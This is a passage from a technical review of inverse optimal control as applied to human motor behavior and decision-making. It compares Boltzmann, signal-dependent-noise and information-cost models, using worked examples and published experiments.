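Most tasks are neither linear-quadratic nor linearly solvable. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate them by replacing the total cost with a quadratic function around the observed trajectory. Let $g$ be the gradient of the total cost with respect to the controls, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives (the Hessian), both evaluated at the controls the person actually used. The integral in the normalizer is then Gaussian, and

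$$\log P(\mathbf{u} \mid x_0) \approx -\frac{1}{2\lambda}g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac12\log\det H - \frac{mT}{2}\log(2\pi\lambda).$$

Levine and Koltun write this Laplace approximation with rewards instead of costs and set $\lambda = 1$. The approximation favors costs under which the demonstration has a small gradient, meaning it is close to a local optimum, and a large curvature, meaning small changes to it would have raised its cost a lot.

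The formula is exact in the linear-quadratic case. There the gradient is $g = H(\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}^*)$, so

$$\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1} g = \tfrac12(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^*)^\top H(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}^*) = C - C^*,$$

and we get the exact likelihood back. For other costs, the approximation still avoids planning, because it needs derivatives only along the observed path. Evaluating it directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of steps. Levine and Koltun reduce this to a linear dependence by also linearizing the dynamics.

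The approximation can fail badly when the demonstration is far from an optimum. Suppose a person makes one movement $u$ with cost $(u^2-1)^2$, so that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally good endpoints. The second derivative is $12u^2 - 4$. At $u = 0.5$ it equals $-1$, so the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. At $u = 0.6$ it is positive but small, and the formula gives an excess cost of 3.7 when the true value is 0.41.

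The problem can be harder to notice with many controls. If two directions have negative curvature, the determinant is positive and the formula returns a finite number, even though the integral it stands for is infinite. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial quadratic cost that is large enough at first to give every direction positive curvature, then reduce it to zero as the estimates improve.

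The approximation also ignores good trajectories far from the observed one. Suppose a person reaches for the right-hand cup of two, and we want to know whether they prefer it or would accept either. If the cost has the same shape around that cup under both hypotheses, the approximation gives them equal likelihoods. Under the exact model, a person who would accept either cup reaches for the right-hand one only half the time, so each such reach is twice as likely if the person prefers that cup. After ten reaches to the right, the odds favoring a preference are 1,024 to 1 under the exact model but still even under the approximation.

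Levine and Koltun present this limitation as an advantage, and sometimes it is. For example, a driver may take every corner perfectly but choose a poor route. A method that assumes the whole route is optimal will distort its cost estimates to explain that choice, while the local method can still learn from how the driver takes corners. In their simulated navigation task, the local method recovered the correct behavior from locally optimal examples, and the two older methods they tested did not. They acknowledge that the local method wastes information when people do choose the best route.

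The method was also tested on people driving a simulated car in three styles. For the aggressive style, the learned costs produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in human drives that were not used to learn the costs. The difference was larger for tailgating, where the learned costs produced 97.5 km/h and the human drives averaged 115.3 km/h.

A local fit does not guarantee a cost function that works elsewhere. Byravan, Montfort and colleagues warn in *Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration* that such methods explain a demonstration by approximating around it, and that the resulting control differs without the same reference path. One response was to go back to sampling. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) estimate the normalizer from trajectories that a robot generates while it learns, which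 lets them use neural-network costs and handle unknown dynamics. Their method still uses the linear-quadratic solution, because the sampler is a linear-Gaussian policy that they improve with a modified Riccati recursion.

### A steering task

In *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, Inga, Köpf and colleagues used Levine and Koltun's formula on a task close to the exact case. Five people turned a spring-loaded steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving reference for 90 seconds. The wheel's dynamics were linear, and the cost was a weighted sum of squared tracking error, squared velocity and squared torque.

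The weight on tracking error relative to torque was between 22.9 and 28.8 for three of the five people and about 14 to 15 for the other two. The models clearly separated these two groups but barely distinguished the people within them. A person's own model fit best for only two of the five, though for the other three it came within 1% of the best fit. Inga and colleagues compared each model with the run they had fitted it to, so the errors don't measure how well the weights predict new behavior.

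The model generally stopped short when the reference jumped to a new position and stayed there. Holding the wheel away from center against the spring takes torque, which the model penalizes. With the estimated weights, the optimal resting position is about 4% short for the most accurate tracker and 8% short for the least accurate. People reached the new position only some of the time, which a single set of weights can't explain.

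### What the data cannot determine

Multiplying all the cost weights and the temperature $\lambda$ by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the scale of the costs from the temperature. If we set two people's effort weights to 1 and the first person's estimated $\lambda$ is twice the second's, the first person may be noisier, or they may care half as much about everything.

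Researchers resolve this by fixing one number. Levine and Koltun fix the temperature, while Inga and colleagues estimate the weights at a temperature of one and then divide them by the torque weight. This division leaves the best path unchanged, as they note, but it discards the estimate of variability unless one also divides the temperature by the torque weight.

The predictions also stay the same if we add $\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$ to the cost of each step and subtract $\Phi(x_T)$ from the final cost, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Every added term except $-\Phi(x_0)$ cancels in the total cost, and that term is the same for every trajectory from a given start.

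In the two-movement example, take $\Phi(x) = \tfrac14x^2$. Each step's cost changes from $\tfrac12u_t^2$ to $\tfrac34u_t^2 + \tfrac12x_tu_t$, and the final cost changes from $\tfrac12x_2^2$ to $\tfrac14x_2^2$. The effort weight rises from 1 to 1.5 and the accuracy weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the person behaves identically. If a modeler allows products of state and control in the cost, the data can't determine how much the person minds effort. Monfort and colleagues avoid this particular ambiguity by assuming that the running cost doesn't depend on position, which is reasonable as long as the reader knows about the assumption.

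In a linearly solvable problem, this freedom disappears because the running cost depends only on the current state and the passive dynamics are fixed. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore claim that a policy determines its costs uniquely. The same kind of restriction appears in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an adversarial method, which learns a reward by training a classifier to tell expert behavior from the model's. They note that the method can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state.

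### Checking for a single temperature

The Boltzmann model uses one temperature for the whole task, and we can test this even though the scale of $\lambda$ is arbitrary. Suppose someone performs the two-movement task many times. Their first movement averages $-x_0/3$ and their second averages $-x_1/2$, as the model with equal weights predicts. The first movement has a variance of 0.06 around this average. In the model, this variance is $2\lambda/3$, so $\lambda = 0.09$.

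The second movement must then vary around $-x_1/2$ with variance $\lambda/2 = 0.045$. If we measure a variance of 0.02 instead, the temperature estimated from the second movement is 0.04, less than half the first estimate. If the model were correct, sampling error would produce a gap this large in only about one in 200 experiments with 50 trials each, but such a gap would not be unusual with ten trials.

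This problem could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary fit. With the weights held at 1, the likelihood is highest at $\lambda = 0.065$, the average of the two estimates. The fitted model then predicts too little variation in the first movement and too much in the second. Monfort and colleagues scored predictions of targets and activities, and Inga and colleagues compared average paths, so neither study tested this relation.

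Changing the costs does not easily make the model fit either. Weighting effort in the second movement and accuracy at the end 2.25 times as heavily would keep the second gain at 1/2 and reduce the variance to $0.09/4.5 = 0.02$. But the gains of 1/3 and 1/2 require equal effort weights in the two movements, unless being away from the target between them also has a cost. That cost would have to be negative, which means the person would prefer to be away from the target halfway through a task whose aim is to reach it.

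## Do human movements follow the linear-quadratic model?

The linear-quadratic model predicts that people's movements vary least in the directions where a deviation would add most to the cost. This prediction holds up well. People achieve their goals reliably with movements that rarely repeat in detail, and Todorov and Jordan (2002) showed in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* that an optimal controller facing uncertainty behaves the same way. It corrects a deviation from its average path only if the deviation interferes with the task, which they call the minimal intervention principle.

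Suppose a person presses on a scale with two fingers and wants a particular total force. Each finger has an effort weight of 1, and an error in the total has a weight of 12. The curvature matrix of the cost is then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 12 \\ 12 & 13 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 25 for changes in the total and 1 for changes in how the fingers share it. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference between the two forces varies five times as much as their sum (in standard deviations). The fingers also compensate for each other. When one presses a newton too hard, the other presses about 0.92 newtons too lightly on average.

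This pattern supports optimal feedback control in general, but not the Boltzmann version specifically. Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* uses a general model with no entropy term for all its simulations. Variability in that model comes from noise in the senses and muscles, including muscle noise that grows with the command. The person corrects errors in the total force but not in how the fingers share it, so only the sharing errors persist. In the Boltzmann model, the pattern is already present in the choice of forces, before any feedback. A press too quick to correct could therefore distinguish the two models. Without an entropy term, the sum and the difference of the finger forces should vary equally in such a press, provided the fingers press equally hard and their noise is independent.

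### Noise that grows with the signal

On this rival account, people intend the best movement every time rather than randomizing, and noise in their nerves, muscles and senses makes the actual movement differ from the intended one. Harris and Wolpert argued in 1998 that the form of this noise shapes how people plan. Larger commands are noisier, so the best movement balances achieving the goal against the variability that its own commands create. According to Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, Harris and Wolpert's model penalized the variance of a movement's endpoint and used no feedback during the movement.

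*Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Todorov, 2005) reviews the direct evidence. When people push against something that doesn't move, the standard deviation of their muscle force grows roughly linearly with the average force, whether they hold the force steady or produce it in bursts. Random firing of nerve cells, combined with the order in which the nervous system recruits them, explains at least part of this. Similarly, the error in judging an object's position by sight grows in proportion to its distance from the center of gaze.

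Todorov adds a third source, noise in the nervous system's estimates. Without it, someone who looked at a stationary object out of the corner of their eye for long enough would know exactly where it was. In experiments, people's error in locating the object quickly levels off above zero.

The force measurements are hard to reconcile with the Boltzmann model, whose control variance depends on neither the state nor the size of the control. The model predicts that someone whose hand is already on the target will keep making random movements as large as the random part of a long reach. But as Todorov points out, an arm resting on a table does not bounce around. A modeler could let the temperature rise with the size of the movement, but then the cost function and a single $\lambda$ would no longer determine the distribution.

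### When noise changes the average movement

The two accounts also differ in what noise does to the average path. Take one movement toward a target at zero, and let the actual movement be $u(1 + \sigma\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. With an accuracy weight $q$ and an effort weight $r$, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \tfrac12 q\left[(x+u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2\right] + \tfrac12 r u^2.$$

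The best intended movement is $u = -Kx$, with

$$K = \frac{q}{r + q + q\sigma^2}.$$

The noise acts like an extra effort weight of $q\sigma^2$, so a person who knows that big movements are inaccurate makes smaller ones. The temperature $\lambda$ does not have this effect.

With $q = r = 1$, we can choose $\lambda = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ so that the two models nearly agree for a person 10 centimeters from the target:

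| Distance to target (cm) | Boltzmann: average movement | Boltzmann: standard deviation | Signal-dependent: average movement | Signal-dependent: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 15 | 1 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

Raising $\lambda$ to 8 doubles the standard deviations in the Boltzmann model without changing the averages. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.4 nearly doubles the standard deviations in the other model, but it also shortens the average movement that starts 10 centimeters away to 4.6 centimeters.

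*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) derives the general result that if all the noise is additive, the average path depends only on the costs, even when people see the state imperfectly. If the noise grows with the signal, the average path also depends on the noise parameters.

Signal-dependent noise also makes the problem harder to solve. With additive noise, a person can work out separately how to estimate the state and how to act on the estimate. With signal-dependent noise, each affects the other, because a stronger action adds noise that makes the next state harder to estimate. Todorov's algorithm finds the best controller for a given estimator, then the best estimator for that controller, and repeats. In his simulations, it converged quickly and never got stuck in a local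 minimum.

However, Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* that the trajectories are no longer Gaussian. After the first movement, the command depends on earlier noise, and the muscles multiply that command by new noise. A product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the exact likelihood from the earlier sections no longer applies.

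### The steering experiment

In *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements*, Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022) tested whether signal-dependent noise improves predictions of average behavior. They asked 14 people to turn a steering wheel that behaved like a damped spring and moved a marker on a screen. The target jumped between the center and 120 degrees to either side, staying in each place for one second. Each person made 14 turns in each direction. Their average speed followed a single bell-shaped curve, much as it does when people reach for something.

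Karg and colleagues fitted three models to each person's turns in one direction and used them to predict that person's turns in the other direction. All three had the same kind of cost function, with weights on effort throughout the movement and on angle error, speed and torque at the end. The first model was deterministic, the second had additive noise, and the third added signal-dependent noise in movement and perception. The researchers measured fit by the variance accounted for, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than a flat line at the data's average over time, and negative for anything worse.

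| Predictions for the unused direction | Deterministic | Additive noise | Signal-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average angle | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| Average speed of turning | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.893 |
| Variance of the angle | – | −7.3 | −7.6 |

The first two columns agree for the averages because additive noise can't change the average path. The signal-dependent model predicted both averages better for every participant, and the differences between models were highly significant ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for the angle and $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ for the speed). The study did not include a Boltzmann model. But a linear-quadratic Boltzmann model has the same average path as the deterministic controller, so with this cost function it would have scored the same 0.926 and 0.514 and left about half of the variation in average speed during a turn unexplained.

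It is less clear that noise is the reason. The signal-dependent model has 11 noise parameters, all of which can affect its average path, while the deterministic model has none. Testing on new data usually guards against rewarding this flexibility, but here the new data were mirror images of the old. Anything that helped a model match the shape of a person's turns to one side would also help it match turns to the other side, whether or not it had to do with noise.

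A missing cost could have had the same effect. If a person sees the state perfectly and their motor noise is proportional to the control, their average path is exactly that of a deterministic controller with the effort weight

$$R_t = R + \sigma^2 B^\top P_{t+1} B,$$

where $P_{t+1}$ is the curvature of the cost-to-go in the noisy problem. Average paths therefore can't distinguish signal-dependent noise from an effort weight that changes during the movement. Karg and colleagues offer as further evidence that, with two outliers set aside, the models that fitted well all had substantial control-dependent noise. We would see the same thing if the noise parameter were standing in for a changing effort weight.

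The variance of the movements could settle this, but the study was too small to measure it well. Both noisy models described the variance closely in the turns used for fitting (averaging 0.88 and 0.90) but very poorly in the others. Karg and colleagues suspect that 14 repetitions were too few. One participant's angle variance peaked at 0.139 in one direction and 0.0165 in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce an eightfold difference between two samples of that size, so a few unusual turns or a real difference between the directions may also have contributed.

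Even a good measurement of one kind of movement might not separate the Boltzmann model from signal-dependent noise. In the usable data just mentioned, the variance rose to a peak near the greatest speed and then fell, and either model could produce such a peak. In the two-movement example of the Boltzmann model, with an accuracy weight of 100, the variance of the position is zero at the start, $0.50\lambda$ after the first movement and $0.01\lambda$ at the end. Separating the models requires changing the distance while keeping the time fixed. The peak should then stay the same in the Boltzmann model, while with purely signal-dependent noise the standard deviation at the peak should grow in proportion to the distance.

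### Inferring costs when beliefs and commands are hidden

Researchers usually record where a hand goes, and not the nerve signals that moved it or where the person thought it was. Schultheis and colleagues developed a way to estimate costs from such recordings. For each candidate set of costs, their method does the following:

1. Use Todorov's algorithm to find how the person would estimate the state and act on the estimate.
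2. Predict the next position, given what the researcher currently thinks the person believes.
3. Score the candidate by how probable the observed position was.
4. Use the observed position to update the estimate of the person's belief, and continue with the next time step.

Suppose a person is 10 centimeters from a target and moves half the distance they perceive, with a motor noise variance of 1. The researcher estimates that the person believes the distance is 10 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 2. The predicted movement is then 5 centimeters, with a variance of $\tfrac14\cdot4 + 1 = 2$. If the person moves 7 centimeters, the researcher's best guess is that they believed the target was 12 centimeters away. That mistaken belief accounts for half of the unexpected 2 centimeters, and motor noise accounts for the other half.

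With signal-dependent noise these updates aren't exactly Gaussian, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate each distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. In tests on simulated reaching movements with three unknown costs, the method estimated the logarithms of the costs with a root mean squared error of 0.027. Leaving signal-dependent noise out of the estimation raised the error to 1.766. Replacing it with additive noise of the right average size still gave an error of 0.702, and a researcher with real data wouldn't know that size in advance.

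These comparisons were with ordinary linear-quadratic-Gaussian models, not with Boltzmann models, and the method took the noise parameters as given. Schultheis and colleagues also fitted real reaching movements, but these came from a rhesus monkey. The fitted model's movements looked much like the monkey's, but this is a weaker test than predicting new movements.

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear tasks and compared it directly with a maximum causal entropy baseline. Both methods had to recover control costs, the cost of speed at the end, motor noise and sensory noise. For each task, they simulated 50 movements for each of 100 sets of parameters. An error of 0.11 here means that the median estimate was off by 11%:

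| Simulated task | Model with explicit noise and beliefs | Maximum causal entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The baseline had to use estimated commands, but its noise estimates were poor even when it received the true commands in the reaching task. It attributes all of a person's variability to the policy and the dynamics, and cannot represent a person's mistaken belief about the state.

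Straub and colleagues describe reaching and navigation as human tasks, but the data came from simulated people who behaved as the explicit model assumes. The results show that the method can recover noise and costs together when behavior fits those assumptions, and that the entropy model can't, but they don't show that real people behave this way.

The method of Straub and colleagues makes a direct test possible, because it can include a randomized maximum causal entropy policy on top of the sensory and motor noise. Fitting the policy and the noise together to human movements could show how much scatter the noise leaves for the policy to explain. The test would require separate measurements of the noise, such as the force measurements that Todorov reviews, because otherwise additive motor noise and deliberate randomness could look the same.

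### What recent work assumes

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often assume signal-dependent noise. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, says that models with such noise give a unifying account of how people move their eyes and arms toward targets. *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, published in 2026, uses a version of Todorov's controller to simulate movements through a series of points and compares that controller with a hierarchical one. Most of the parameters come from Todorov's 2005 paper and stay fixed throughout, so the study compares control strategies but does not test the noise model.

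*Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human operators, lists three features of human variability from the motor-control literature. Variability grows with the size of the command, it drifts slowly over time, and people interrupt it with brief corrections when precision matters, especially near the end of a task. The slow drift is a further problem for the Boltzmann model, in which deviations from the person's average response are independent from one step to the next.

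Muscles can account for some of this drift, because they smooth the commands they receive. The steering study represents them as two filters in a row, each with a time constant of 40 milliseconds. If the commands contain independent noise, the correlation between the force now and the force a time $t$ later is

$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{\tau}\right)e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.04 \text{ seconds}.$$

This correlation is 0.29 after 0.1 seconds and 0.04 after 0.2 seconds. A model that includes the muscles in its state can therefore explain brief correlations. If the unexplained part of someone's force keeps the same direction for half a second, it needs another source, such as a mistaken belief about where their hand is.

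### Attitudes to risk

When outside noise increases, a person's gain should stay the same under the causal policy and fall under the optimistic trajectory posterior. In 2005, Todorov noted that nobody had yet applied risk-sensitive controllers to biological movement.

In *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010) had people steer a virtual ball toward a target while random forces pushed it around. People lost points both for missing the target and for the control they used. The researchers varied the amount of noise and the relative penalties for errors and control. Because they set the penalties, they could tell a change in risk attitude from a change in preferences, at least if people cared about the points as intended.

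As the noise increased, people became more cautious, as a risk-averse controller would. Such a controller's gain rises with the noise, but the trajectory posterior predicts that the gain falls. Adjusting the temperature $\lambda$ can't fix this, because the model's risk parameter is $-1/\lambda$, which is negative, meaning risk-seeking, at every positive temperature. The causal model does better because it isn't optimistic, but it predicts that the gain doesn't change with the noise.

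Signal-dependent motor noise doesn't explain the result either. If the person can see the ball clearly, their gain depends on how noisy their own commands are, but not on how much independent noise the environment adds. An unusual cost function might explain it. If a person's dislike of errors rises faster than the square of the error, they would correct more strongly under noise even if they were risk-neutral, because noise makes large errors more likely. Scoring the task in points makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because people may dislike large losses disproportionately.

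In a later experiment, *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011) measured attitudes to effort more directly. People chose between an action that always took the same effort and a risky one whose effort varied. The experimenters adjusted the risky action's average effort until people chose both actions equally often. A risk-neutral person is indifferent when the averages are equal. An optimist would accept about $\mathrm{Var}/(2\lambda)$ of extra average effort for the chance of an easy trial, or 0.4 units if the variance is 4 and $\lambda = 5$. A risk-averse person would choose the risky action half the time only if it took less effort on average.

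*Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* finds that risk also affects how people use what they see. When every response took the same effort, people combined information much as Bayesian inference predicts. When some responses took more effort than others, people biased their responses, and the bias was larger when the feedback was more ambiguous. The bias disappeared when the feedback was clear, so people weren't simply avoiding effort. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, uncertainty about an estimate doesn't change how a person responds to it.

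## Do human choices and plans follow the linearly solvable model?

In a linearly solvable problem, a person starts from passive dynamics and is penalized for departing from them. A drifting boat's passive dynamics come from physics, but a choice between two buttons has no physical equivalent. Psychologists therefore interpret the passive dynamics as what the person would do by default, out of habit or without thinking. The KL divergence is then the penalty for overriding that default.

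### Thinking as an information cost

Ortega and Braun gave an influential argument for this penalty in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). They had already argued in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) that any real decision-maker is a physical system, so finding a good action uses resources that standard utility theory ignores. As *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains, they treat a change in choice probabilities like an isothermal transformation, a physical change at constant temperature.

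Compressing a gas illustrates where the logarithm comes from. Halving the volume of an ideal gas at constant temperature takes work proportional to $\log 2$, whatever the starting volume. Similarly, narrowing eight equally likely options to four, then two, then one adds a penalty of $\lambda\log 2$ at each step. The total, $\lambda\log 8$, is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the final choice from the uniform default.

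For brains this is an analogy. The physical minimum for erasing one bit at body temperature is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, and a brain uses about 20 joules a second, so this limit can't explain how much energy thinking uses. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, rely on a weaker claim. They treat information as an abstract measure of how well someone distinguishes between options, which should rise with any resource the person uses sensibly, such as time.

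The main objection is that other costs predict similar choices. Take two options that a person would choose equally often by default, and let $\lambda = 1$. If one option is better by 1, the KL cost predicts that they choose it 73% of the time. A quadratic cost of $2(q-\tfrac12)^2$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing the better option, predicts 75%. An experimenter would need about 2,200 choices for that difference to reach two standard errors. (If the option is better by 2, the predictions are 88% and 100%, which are much easier to tell apart.)

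Choices can follow the exponential rule exactly even without an information cost. This happens if a person's valuation of each option includes a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a particular skewed bell curve, and they pick whichever option seems best. So a smooth relation between value and choice is weak evidence for an information cost. Observing how choices change with the default, the stakes or the time to think is more informative.

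### Replanning with a stored map

In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) turned Todorov's equations into a theory of how the brain plans. Ordinary planning is slow because the best choice now depends on the best choices later, and a change of goal can alter all of these choices. In the linear model, most of the calculation doesn't depend on the goals, so the brain could do it once and store the result.

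Let $T$ hold the default probabilities of moving between ordinary states, and $P$ those of stepping from an ordinary state to a goal. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\exp(q(x)/\lambda)$ and $g$ lists the desirabilities of the goals, the linear planning equation becomes

$$Dz = Tz + Pg, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = MPg, \quad M = (D - T)^{-1}.$$

Piray and Daw call $M$ the default representation. It measures how close states are to one another for someone who follows the default, counting the costs along the way. When the value of a goal changes, only $g$ changes, and one matrix multiplication gives the new plan.

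In the earlier corridor with a left exit, rooms A and B, and a right exit, the stored numbers for room A are 0.190 for the left exit and 0.035 for the right. When either exit will do, a person in A goes left 82% of the time. Adding a reward of 3 at the right exit multiplies that exit's desirability by $e^3 \approx 20$. B's desirability, computed from the same stored numbers, is then 3.86, compared with 1 for the left exit, so the person goes right 79% of the time.

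An older proposal, the successor representation, stores how often someone will visit each state under a fixed policy. If that policy is a random walk, the representation gives B a value of zero after the change, because a random walk from B reaches the reward two times in three but takes two steps on average. Leaving by the left exit is also worth zero, so the person would be indifferent. But walking straight from B to the right exit earns 2. The successor representation misses this because it keeps later choices fixed when the reward changes.

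Blocking a path changes $M$. Piray and Daw show that one can correct the old matrix with little computation by adding a term whose rank equals the number of states whose exits have changed.

They compare the model with several established findings:

| Task | Reported behavior | How the model reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward devaluation | Rats avoid the path to a box where they received a shock, on the first attempt | Uses the old $M$ with a new value for the box |
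| Policy revaluation | People often change their first choice after a large reward appears at an end state they used to avoid | Later choices adjust along with the first one |
| Detour | Animals find another route around a new barrier | Corrects $M$ for the blocked path |
| Stroop task (naming the ink color of a printed color word) | People tend to read the word instead, but less often when correct answers earn money | Reading has a higher default probability, and reward offsets it |
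| Pavlovian cues | A cue for one food makes rats favor the lever for that food, even when they are full | The cue raises the default probability of that outcome |

These comparisons are all simulations. Piray and Daw set $\lambda$ by hand, usually to 1, and did not estimate it or the default from anyone's choices. In the Stroop simulation, they gave color naming a default probability of 0.2 and a reward of 2. If errors earn nothing, the formula gives 65% correct answers, and doubling the reward raises this to 93%. The simulation therefore reproduces the direction of the effect but doesn't test its size.

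The model also produces habits if the default slowly learns from the person's own behavior. Piray and Daw trained it for 1,000 episodes to find a goal in one of four rooms. The trained default helped when they moved the goal within the same room, but when they moved it to another room, the model kept entering the old one and did worse than a model with a uniform default.

Habits and Stroop errors are better evidence for the KL cost than for the theory of planning. Piray and Daw point out that a learner with no map, such as Todorov's Z-learning, would show the same biases if it were penalized for departing from the default. The replanning experiments test the map, but other planners that take later choices into account can also reproduce the results.

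Outcomes that depend on chance provide a sharper test. Suppose one action leads to a state where, whatever the person does next, they gain 10 or lose 10 with equal probability, so the state is worth zero on average. The linear model treats the outcome as something the person can influence and, with a uniform default and $\lambda = 1$, values the state at 9.3. The trajectory model's error about the lift bridge was the same. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make such errors or avoid them with slower, step-by-step planning, which should show up in their response times. They knew of no test of this prediction.

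### Puzzles against the clock

If $\lambda$ reflects limited thinking, it should fall when people have more time. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this with 30 people online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles. Participants had to choose three colors, each black or white, so that every patch had at least one match. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct. After 90 practice trials of 10 seconds each, they did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they had.

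Ortega and Stocker fitted the rule

$$P(y \mid \text{puzzle}, \text{time}) \propto P(y)\,\exp\big(\beta_{\text{time}}\, U_{\text{puzzle}}(y)\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda,$$

to each person's answers $y$. Here $P(y)$ is the default and $U$ is the value the person puts on each answer. The estimated $\beta$ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so going from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds added about as much as going from 2.5 to 5. With less time, people fell back on answers that were common overall.

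The average error of the fit was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a Boltzmann rule without a default. The lower error supports including a default, but less strongly than it appears to, because Ortega and Stocker took $P(y)$ from the same test answers to which they fitted the model, and they did not report predictions for new trials.

They also estimated $U$ from the answers, so the experiment can't show how close people came to the best possible performance. It does test whether one set of values per puzzle fits the answers at all three durations. Five puzzles, eight answers per puzzle and three durations give 105 independent choice probabilities. Given the default, the model describes them with 37 numbers, so the good fit is meaningful.

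In this model, the estimated values can be flat either because participants don't care about the right answer or because they don't know it. The fifth puzzle was the most common practice puzzle with the colors reversed, but participants had not practiced this version and didn't learn to solve it. Its estimated values were fairly flat, even though a correct answer counted as much as in any other puzzle.

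### Reaching with little time to plan

Schach and colleagues could calculate a bound because their task defined success and they measured motor noise separately. Ten people used a robotic handle to reach for one of four overlapping targets, 15 centimeters away and 2.5 degrees apart. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds, but the researchers varied the time allowed for starting it, using either 300 milliseconds or a shorter limit set for each person. Average reaction times were 202 and 154 milliseconds, respectively.

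The researchers measured how much information each endpoint gave about which target had appeared. With equally likely targets, this rose from 1.42 bits under the short limit to 1.56 bits under the long one, or about 3 bits per second of extra reaction time. People also hit the target more often. The model gives the highest possible hit rate for a given amount of information, and people achieved more than 92% of the possible improvement over responding without any information.

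Participants' efficiency fell to about 86% when one target was more likely than the others. The information needed for the best performance drops from about 1.7 to 1.2 bits in that case, because a person can prepare for the common target. Participants did use less information (1.01 and 1.09 bits) and hit about as often as before, but Schach and colleagues suggest that they hadn't fully adapted their default to the new probabilities.

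Endpoints in this experiment were also more scattered when people had less time to plan, even among movements of similar speed. Some of the scatter therefore arises before the movement begins, so motor noise doesn't explain all of it. But more time would improve performance under almost any theory of decision-making, as Schach and colleagues acknowledge. Performance close to the bound is more specific evidence for bounded rationality, though with ten people and two time limits, the experiment is only a modest test of how performance depends on information.

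### Compressing a policy

In these experiments the default can adapt to the task. Theories of policy compression make the stronger assumption that the default equals the person's own average behavior, the default that minimizes the average KL cost. The person then saves effort by responding similarly in different situations.

Suppose three signals out of four call for the left key, the fourth calls for the right key, and a correct response is worth $2\lambda$. The best compressed policy presses left 83% of the time, though only 75% of the signals call for it. It errs on 3% of the left signals and 39% of the right ones.

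Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found this kind of bias across several tasks. Participants favored actions that were common overall, especially when the best actions overlapped between situations, and the bias grew when they had more to remember. This is better evidence for a KL cost than a smooth choice curve is, because simple noise in valuing the options would not favor common actions.

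People may also ignore some actions altogether. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, published in 2025, gave participants many possible actions and varied their response deadlines. Most earned close to the maximum possible for their policy's complexity, and even closer to the maximum for someone who considers only as many actions as they used. Thirteen participants did much worse, earning less than they would have by always choosing a safe action.

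### Stopping the search early

A person with limited time might search for a good plan and stop before finishing, rather than balance reward against divergence. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model people this way in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Each person has a budget, such as the number of steps they look ahead, and the researcher infers it together with their goals. This is practical for methods that improve an answer step by step, because one run at the largest budget also gives the answers for all smaller ones.

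Their clearest result comes from simulated maze walkers with budgets between 1 and 20 steps. The budget model predicted 44% of moves, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. But the simulation used the budget model to generate the moves, so this result shows only that the method can recover budgets when they exist.

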